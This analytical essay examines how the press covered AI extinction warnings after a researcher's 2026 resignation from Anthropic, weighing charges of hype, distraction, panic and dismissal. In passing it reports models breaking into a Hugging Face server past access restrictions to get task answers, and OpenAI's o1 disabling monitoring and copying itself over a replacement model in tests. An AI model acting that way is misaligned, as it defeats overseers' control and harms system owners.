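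The denial is a different matter because much of what made Coxon persuasive, including his account of his motives, his shares and his colleagues' private beliefs, depended on his honesty. If he said he had no outside help while a firm was arranging his interviews, a reporter has good reason to check the rest of his account more carefully. To settle the question, a reporter would need to know when he made the denial, when DEY. began work and who paid. If DEY. started after the denial, he may have been telling the truth. If one of the safety institutes paid, stories that quoted Coxon and Soares as independent sources were describing a single publicity campaign.

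### Bode's charge that the press invented a sentient machine

Karl Bode's *Lazy Journalism*, also published on 24 September, was the angriest criticism of the coverage. Bode accused the press of telling the public that software had gained "human-level awareness" and was about to kill everyone on the planet. He wrote that Coxon's main worry was that software had become sentient, escaped and begun improving itself, and he called this "documentably false". In his view, the whole news cycle rested on baseless remarks from chief executives and the "vibes" of a man who had worked at Anthropic for four months.

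The charge about sentience doesn't fit the reports in the table, none of which describes any AI as sentient, conscious or as aware as a person. AP wrote about systems that might "elude human control". Coxon said the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, not that they had built it, and he used the future tense when he wrote about superhuman systems. He came closest to describing AI as aware when he said that models "know" when someone is testing them, but a program can detect a test without having any feelings about it.

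Bode may have had other outlets in mind, since there were far more than four. But the only newspaper whose coverage he quotes is The New York Times, which he says told listeners that Coxon's "rebellion" would "change everything". Those words exaggerate the importance of a resignation, but they don't attribute a mind to a machine. Bode treated a forecast about future systems as a false report about present ones, which made the coverage look easier to refute than it was.

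Bode had a stronger case when he complained that Coxon and others gave "zero evidence" that AI was poised to kill everyone, and the reports support him on the forecast of extinction. He was also right that four months at Anthropic was a short time, which Fortune's headline obscured. But he left out Coxon's years at OpenAI, which made his figure as misleading as Fortune's, in the opposite direction. He wrote that Coxon had spoken up only after making "a small fortune" but didn't give an amount or mention the Anthropic shares that Coxon had left behind.

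Bode also cited Coxon's Fox News interview against him, because Coxon had agreed with Trump that doomsday scenarios about global warming were "overplayed". Bode thought this suggested an unreliable narrator, and he criticised journalists for never asking whom Coxon had voted for. A person's vote has little to do with whether colleagues told him they feared extinction, but the climate remark is more relevant. Coxon was asking the public to take one scientific warning of catastrophe seriously while dismissing another supported by far more measurements, and an interviewer could fairly have asked why he treated them differently.

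Finally, Bode observed that nothing had changed, because no law had passed and no company had slowed down. Sixteen days is too short to expect a law from Congress, but by then the promise that a resignation would "change everything" already looked silly.

### Whether it deserved the attention

There is a good case for covering the resignation. A researcher left one of the world's leading AI companies, gave up shares to do so and publicly accused it of endangering everyone. A similar resignation and accusation at an airline or a drug company would have made the news too. Financial sacrifice is a reasonable test of sincerity, and Axios was right to ask about it. Mills contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, "presumably" once their stock had vested.

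Coxon also gained something by resigning, because fame has value. He told Wired that he might write independent commentary or work for an auditor or regulator, and Pearl said he would have more choices than he had a week before. In any case, his sincerity was the part of his story that least needed proof, since Hubinger's reply had already shown that people at Anthropic held such fears. Readers still lacked help in judging whether those fears were justified.

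Some journalists noticed this. On 11 September, Cole (2026) and three colleagues at the technology site 404 Media discussed how to talk about AI doom in *Behind the Blog*, a column on how they had put the week's stories together. On 22 September, under a headline about who should be believed, Hugh Linehan wrote in the Irish Times that the coverage left readers short of answers. Judging by the four reports, his complaint is fairer than Bode's. The reports contained few outright falsehoods, but someone who read all four would still not have known how AI was supposed to kill anyone or why many computer scientists doubt that it will.

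In October, the freelance writer Jones (2026) made a similar complaint in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug. He wrote that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence" and that some interviewers had simply reacted with horror. He named no interviewer, and he went too far in saying that there is no evidence at all of AI improving itself. An Anthropic manager had said in April that AI wrote nearly all of the company's code, which is at least a step toward self-improvement, though far from a machine redesigning itself unaided.

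Philip Ball had complained that CNN left questions unasked in its interview with Coxon, and the same complaint applies to Axios's interview. Axios established when Coxon's shares would have vested, but did not report asking what evidence would persuade him that he was wrong.

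## Whether the coverage advertises AI, distracts, frightens or plays the danger down

Many critics of the Coxon coverage cared more about its effect on the audience than about whether reporters had quoted him correctly. Within a month of his resignation, writers had complained that extinction talk advertises AI, that it distracts from harm AI already does, that it spreads panic, and that people had denied the danger for too long. An accurate article can still do any of these things, so checking its quotations won't answer the complaints.

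### Extinction talk as advertising

A company that warns its product could kill everyone also tells people that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, calls this "criti-hype", a word coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The charge can hold even when the warnings are sincere, and Seymour has no doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic colleague who backed him, believe what they say.

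Philip Ball makes a broader version of the charge in Prospect. He thinks technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so the danger looks like further proof of their brilliance. The companies have been so successful, he adds, that they now seem to believe the myth themselves. Interviewers then defer to them. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god." instead of asking how anybody arrives at such a number.

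The best single example of coverage that could have advertised AI is a 2023 New York Times profile of Anthropic, "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) points out that it appeared on the day the company launched its chatbot Claude 2. The profile described employees who worried obsessively about catastrophe, and then a training technique that, according to Anthropic, made its chatbot misbehave less often, so readers learned of the danger and of a safer product in the same article. Companies often give reporters access around a launch, so nobody may have planned to use the fear as a selling point, but it would have worked as one anyway.

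Critics also say such talk steers regulation. The news site Truthdig, which republished Seymour's essay as *Discipline and Punish* (2026), wrote in its summary that the threat "is used to misdirect both opposition and regulation". If the main danger is a future superintelligence, the people building it look like the only ones qualified to control it, and lawmakers may spend their time on imagined systems instead of those on sale. The AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, whom Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote, calls this a "disempowerment narrative".

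One reply is that the warning is older than the companies. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and Yudkowsky had been giving warnings since the early 2000s. OpenAI's launch announcement of December 2015, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, already said it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do. OpenAI had no chatbot to sell at the time, and Seymour himself says that such fears were part of the reason for founding OpenAI. So the companies didn't invent the story to sell their products. But an old and sincere fear can still help sales, so this reply doesn't answer the AI Now Institute's argument that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction both support an image of AI with supreme abilities.

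Another reply is that many people who give the warning have nothing to sell. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His change of mind was worth reporting, but he was announcing a move to OpenAI's non-profit safety team, so he isn't an outsider. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, is a better example, because it has no AI product and wants governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues put such campaigners in a separate category, "Panic-as-a-Business", because their organisations depend on people taking the fear seriously. These campaigners do have an interest in the warning, but no reason to make OpenAI look attractive.

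The consequences of the September warnings also seem bad for a sales campaign. Senator Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Lennard reported that Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slowdown, and that AI shares had fallen during "the latest doom cycle". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reported that Amodei wanted companies and governments to "pace" the most advanced work and let in more outside observers. This evidence is inconclusive, because share prices move for many reasons over a few days and people can call for a slowdown without acting on it.

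Seymour answers that apocalyptic claims haven't hurt the companies' value, citing internal reports that value Anthropic at $965 billion. That suggests the warnings haven't frightened investors away, but it doesn't show that they attracted any. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the faster development then made more people worry.

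Seymour also argues that the story depends on a confusion about goals. He thinks a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does. He says researchers describe its regular behaviour as a "goal" because this helps them predict it, then treat that description as a force inside the machine that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. He applies this argument to the attack on Hugging Face, in which he says "nothing went rogue".

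He is right about the word "rogue", but his own account of the attack supports part of the warning. He says the models inferred that a server at Hugging Face held the answers to their tasks and worked out how to get past the restrictions on their internet access. Nobody had asked them to break into that server. Bostrom's paperclip machine also does what its makers told it to do, but causes harm through the means it uses. Whether such a system "really" has goals is an important question in philosophy, but the answer makes much less difference to the owner of a server it breaks into.

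People who dislike AI companies can also spread their claims. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* complains that even politicians known for opposing Silicon Valley, including Sanders, who wants to ban the industry's most ambitious product, repeat the idea that an AI revolution is near and so overlook the risk of a financial crash. Others use the same warnings against the industry. The summary of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the future, whether or not extinction is likely. If the warnings persuade people to ban the product, they have failed as advertising, even if they also convince people that it is powerful.

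### The charge of distraction

Natasha Lennard argues in The Intercept that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms AI already causes. This version of the distraction charge is hard to rebut because it doesn't depend on motives. She also finds the timing suspicious, since the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

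This argument is weak on timing, because an employee's resignation set off the September coverage and Anthropic didn't choose the date. The opposition Lennard describes also seems to have been growing while extinction was in the headlines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction coverage crowds it out.

Seymour gives a clearer example of someone ranking the dangers, taken from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Musk says that climate change is bad but won't kill everyone, whereas AI could. A politician who accepts that comparison has a reason to put climate change second. *Nature* objected to this kind of reasoning in a 2023 editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the extinction warning comes mainly from wealthy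 people in the global North, and that misinformation had already done harm in Kenya and elsewhere before chatbots existed.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the charge that discussing existential risk distracts from current harms as a chain of cause and effect. The first link is that this discussion increases hype and investment. Others concern the prominence of technology executives and the way people frame the problem. For each link, the paper examines whether the effect occurs, whether discussing existential risk causes it, and whether it leads people to neglect current harms, all of which a critic has to show. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms, but they can do so without mentioning extinction.

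### What happened when people read extinction headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested directly whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to hunt for striking results afterwards.

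Each experiment randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

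Participants then rated AI's benefits, its existential risks, and immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate risks, participants who read about extinction should have rated those risks lower.

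| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
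| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

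The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was modest, at 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 7% of the range, but participants had read only five headlines. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks also went up. Only one of the seven was significant after adjustment, a rise in the first experiment. Alarm about extinction may therefore have slightly increased other worries about AI.

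The exception is the second experiment, in which participants' ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be if they occurred fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. That is a plausible form of distraction, because losing a job may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment, which used the same scale and a larger sample, found a slight rise. The third wasn't an exact repeat, though. Its questions had the same purpose, but participants rated all the statements rather than one of each kind.

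The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper says that extinction narratives "do not distract", which is too strong given the −0.42. When presenting the results, they accurately say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

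People who fear extinction welcomed the study. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, said that Hoes had checked the claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true". The post also pointed out that Hoes had called the warnings "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, which suggested that any bias she had would have been against this result. That is a fair reason to trust the finding, but it is about readers' opinions just after they had seen a few headlines.

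### What readers' answers can't settle

Survey participants can give every danger a high score, but editors and legislators have limited time and staff to divide among them. A newspaper with two technology reporters has to decide whether one of them spends the week on a warning from Anthropic or on a data centre's water supply, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. If the newspaper chooses the warning, its coverage of the data centre suffers even if readers remain just as worried about water, and they may never learn what went unreported.

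Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which are closer to real choices, but their main test of distraction used the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction of individuals but don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented social and environmental harms.

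The best available evidence on newsrooms goes against the strong form of the charge that extinction stories distract from other AI harms. In the 27-country count of articles from 2022 to 2024, stories about societal harms such as lost jobs outnumbered stories about existential risk by seven to one. But the count can't show how many more there would have been without the extinction stories, and it stops well before September 2026. A better test would compare the same newsrooms' coverage of jobs, surveillance and data centres during a week when extinction dominates the news with their coverage in the weeks before.

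In at least one case, talk of extinction had the opposite effect on legislators, leading them to say publicly that present dangers should come first. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it accepted that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out. One parliamentary report can't show how Congress or the European Union spent its time, and the Zurich experiments didn't measure that either.

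### The charge that the press spreads panic

A technopanic is public alarm about a new technology that is out of proportion to the evidence. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* is the fullest argument that the press has helped to create one about AI. Weiss-Blatt wrote it with Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley, who worked for the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, two American policy organisations. All three say they fear rules that could "chill or cancel beneficial innovation", but they accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics are level-headed.

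Critics attribute the growing alarm mostly to incentives. Ian Hogarth said that his 2023 essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. Steve Rose of The Guardian reported that an article on the worst ways AI could turn out had five times as many readers as one on the best. Critics say that once a frightening story succeeds, other outlets copy it and try to go further. TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on a cover in June 2023. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, blamed falling advertising income and shrinking newsrooms, which leave reporters little time for better coverage.

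Weiss-Blatt developed the argument in an essay for the science site Freethink, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, after interviewing AI journalists. Some of them gave her reasons for the negative coverage that don't depend on chasing clicks. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said journalists can't hold a company to account by congratulating it. Karen Hao said AI produces stronger feelings than social media did because its implications are more extreme, and that people's long-term fears grow out of real short-term ones.

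The strongest evidence that coverage amplified fear concerns the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories and, according to a summary by Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, found that most did not envisage the apocalyptic outcome described in parts of the letter. Many were far more worried about present problems. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". News stories that treated every signature as support for the letter's most frightening passages therefore exaggerated how many experts shared that fear, which reporters could have discovered by calling a few signatories.

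Other parts of the report are weaker. It says that existential risk "gets most of the attention", which the content analyses contradict. It also lists signs that an article is part of a technopanic. Some of these, such as religious language and constant references to *The Terminator*, are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but another is a call for sweeping regulation. Such regulation might be sensible if the danger is real, so treating the call as a sign of panic assumes that the danger isn't real. As evidence about politicians, the report cites the rise in AI-related bills in American states from over 90 in mid-2023 to nearly 600 by April 2024, but that total doesn't separate bills prompted by fear of extinction from other AI bills.

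The same charge reappeared in September 2026. *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria*, in the conservative American outlet The Daily Wire, listed the many outlets that had run stories about Coxon and pointed out that he wanted governments to regulate AI and slow it down. Axios itself wrote of an "online panic". Coxon's post got a huge number of views, but that doesn't show whether it frightened the people who saw it.

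### Whether the public is frightened, and why

To show that the press caused a panic, critics would need evidence that people became unusually afraid and that the coverage was the reason. The Zurich surveys provide some evidence on the first point. In June 2024, a year after the extinction statement, participants thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm, and less capable of it. These answers don't suggest a panic about extinction, though the participants, drawn from a paid online panel balanced for ideology and gender, don't represent the whole American public.

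Campaigners have found the public hard to alarm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public action. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health, which the researchers tested on 1,063 people, raised concern more. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for stronger rules on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work. If extinction messages move people so little, the press can hardly have caused mass panic with them, but the movement has also spent a lot of effort on an appeal that doesn't work very well.

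Alarm seems to come in short bursts around particular events, which doesn't fit the idea that the press has kept the public frightened since 2023. In late March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy remarked that people had stopped discussing the apocalypse. By the autumn, Platformer, Casey Newton's technology newsletter, was calling existential risk a former "fringe obsession" that was "suddenly all anyone is talking about".

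Coverage can still raise concern. Hoes and Gilardi assigned headlines at random and found that they raised perceived catastrophic risk. Hou and colleagues found a larger effect from longer articles that warned of catastrophe. Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts or how much of it remains when people see the warning among sport, weather and messages from friends.

People heard Coxon's warning only weeks after learning that AI models had broken into real companies' systems. If polls taken before and after September 2026 found that concern had risen, they couldn't show whether frightening coverage or the events themselves had raised it. Researchers could better separate these effects by asking the same people several times and recording which stories they had seen, though people who already worry about AI probably click on more of those stories.

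Even good evidence that the public is afraid wouldn't prove a panic, because "panic" means excessive fear. People who put the chance of extinction at 10% will think the public far too calm, while those who put it at zero will consider even one front-page story hysterical. Critics can avoid this dispute by objecting to particular exaggerations that are wrong whatever the true risk is, such as the robots that The Independent added to the 2023 statement.

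### The charge that the press plays the danger down

The opposite complaint is that journalists treat a serious possibility as an eccentric belief or a sales trick. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues from ordinary risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should start to take it seriously. Airline passengers, for example, expect engines to be inspected even if they think a crash is unlikely.

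*Big bang, low bar* mainly criticises the Nature editorial, which contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks", and asks why people shouldn't care about both. It also criticises a Washington Post article about elite universities. The article called extinction a "purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". An editorial can argue for different priorities, but the newspaper's description is more open to objection because every risk that hasn't yet happened, including a war between nuclear powers, is hypothetical in the same sense.

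Supporters of this argument sometimes overlook that if a big enough disaster deserves attention at any probability, anyone can demand coverage by imagining something terrible. Journalists need some evidence that a disaster is possible before giving much weight to its size. In 2023 they had mostly arguments and expert opinion, but by September 2026 models had also broken into other organisations' computers. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, relied on reports of such break-ins when he urged readers of The Nation, a left-wing magazine, to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively".

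Journalists mock the people who give the warning often enough to support the charge. The New Yorker described Bostrom's vegetable smoothies, and Gizmodo called Coxon a "Doomlord". Weiss-Blatt, who thinks the press is too kind to such people, does something similar in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026). She criticises a documentary for placing Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer science, alongside Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write one, and two guests on a screen may look equally qualified when they aren't. But he has also worked on the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, and a viewer would need to know that too to decide how much weight to give him.

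Journalists can also let suspicion about marketing replace an examination of the claim. A journalist who attributes a company's warning to its wish for investment has offered a theory about its motive but hasn't told readers whether the warning is true, which it may be even if the theory is correct.

### Casey Newton against "fake and sucks"

Newton's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, is the best-known argument for taking the danger seriously. It divided critics of AI into two camps. People outside the industry tended to think that AI "is fake and sucks", while those who work in it or study it closely tended to think it is "real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second camp.

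According to Newton, the first camp argues that language models can't become superintelligent because they only predict text and don't understand it. The camp also believes that making the models bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, that these limits are permanent, and that the companies will therefore never earn back what they have spent. Newton thinks people take comfort from the unstated conclusion that superintelligence isn't coming soon and nobody needs to prepare for it.

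He answered that AI was plainly useful. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year, and AI systems had helped to detect tuberculosis and restore a patient's lost voice. He accused sceptics of "staring at the floor" while engineers raised the ceiling. His main example was Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology who had published lists of questions that OpenAI's early models got wrong. By 2023 GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Marcus told Newton that companies train new models on the examples he publishes, and that the models still fail on slight variations.

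As evidence of danger, Newton cited an Amazon security chief who said that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. He also cited OpenAI's tests of its model o1. In scenarios where developers planned to shut the model down and were monitoring it, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. When it found memos about its replacement, it tried to copy itself over the new model in 2% of cases. Newton added that OpenAI had given the model free rein to be devious and that there was "probably no reason to panic".

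The essay provoked a week of replies. Marcus complained in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton had never engaged deeply with his arguments about the limits of language models, and had left out that the heads of Microsoft and Google had recently come to similar conclusions. Edward Ongweso Jr wrote in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024) that Newton "only vaguely gestures at dangers". Disconnect, in *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, called the essay a "broadside against AI skeptics" and said that some sceptics had damaged their careers by speaking out, while the industry promoted critics of its own choosing.

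Others rejected the two camps. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley proposed at least nine kinds of sceptic, including "Technical AI Skeptics", who study what the technology can and can't do and enjoy finding its faults, but don't believe AI is fake. Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley listed in that group, thought the description fitted him. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, the political scientist Dave Karpf suggested that AI is real but companies manufacture the hype, a position Newton had left no room for. Stiefel wrote in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk* that Newton answered his critics while "basically doubling down".

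Newton has turned out to be right about what AI can do. Marcus said generative AI would "soon flame out", but two years later the models were proving theorems and breaking into well-defended computer systems. Marcus could reply that he also said progress would probably need something beyond more data and computing power, and that later models did also learn to reason through a problem before answering. Still, a reader who accepted the "fake and sucks" view in 2024 would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

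Newton's critics were right to distinguish the essay's claim that AI is real from its claim that AI is dangerous. Popularity and investment are evidence for the first claim but do little to support the second. The Amazon figures don't show how many of the attacks used AI. The o1 results are relevant to loss of control, but they come from a test designed to bring out bad behaviour. None of the evidence concerns extinction, and Newton mostly didn't claim that it did. He wrote about newsletters and social media, so the essay is only indirect evidence about newspapers. It does show why a journalist who thinks AI doesn't work would see no point in reporting that it might be dangerous.

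### Which charges can be true together

Critics often make several of these charges at once, and most combinations are consistent. The answers below assume the charges refer to the same coverage.

| Charges | Can both be true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and distraction | Yes | A story can make a product look powerful and take the place of one about data centres |
| Advertising and panic | Yes | People can be impressed and frightened by the same claim |
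| Distraction and panic | Yes | Alarmed editors may drop other subjects, though readers' other worries needn't fall |
| Distraction and playing down | Yes, if the coverage is plentiful but shallow | Extinction can fill the page while the writer treats it as a joke |
| Advertising and playing down | Only if the warning has substance | A true warning can still sell a product, but dismissing an empty one plays nothing down |
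| Panic and playing down | No | One says that the alarm is greater than the danger, the other that it is smaller |

Coverage can exaggerate the danger in some outlets or at some times and play it down in others. The Daily Mail may frighten its readers on the same day that a magazine publishes a piece mocking the people giving the warning, and the press may neglect the subject in March and exaggerate it in September. A critic who accuses "the media" of either therefore needs to name outlets and dates.

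The criticisms also conflict over regulation. Truthdig's summary says that fear of extinction misdirects regulation in ways that benefit the industry. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say the same fear produces strict laws that hurt it. Each could be right about a different law, since rules that burden small developers might protect large ones. But a single law can't leave the leading companies alone and also stop them from building their most advanced models.

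If Congress passed Sanders's proposal to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, AI companies would lose the product many investors are betting on, and it would be hard to defend the theory that extinction talk shields them from regulation. If Congress instead debated superintelligence for a year, passed nothing and dropped its work on data centres, Lennard would have the evidence of distraction that the Zurich experiments couldn't provide.
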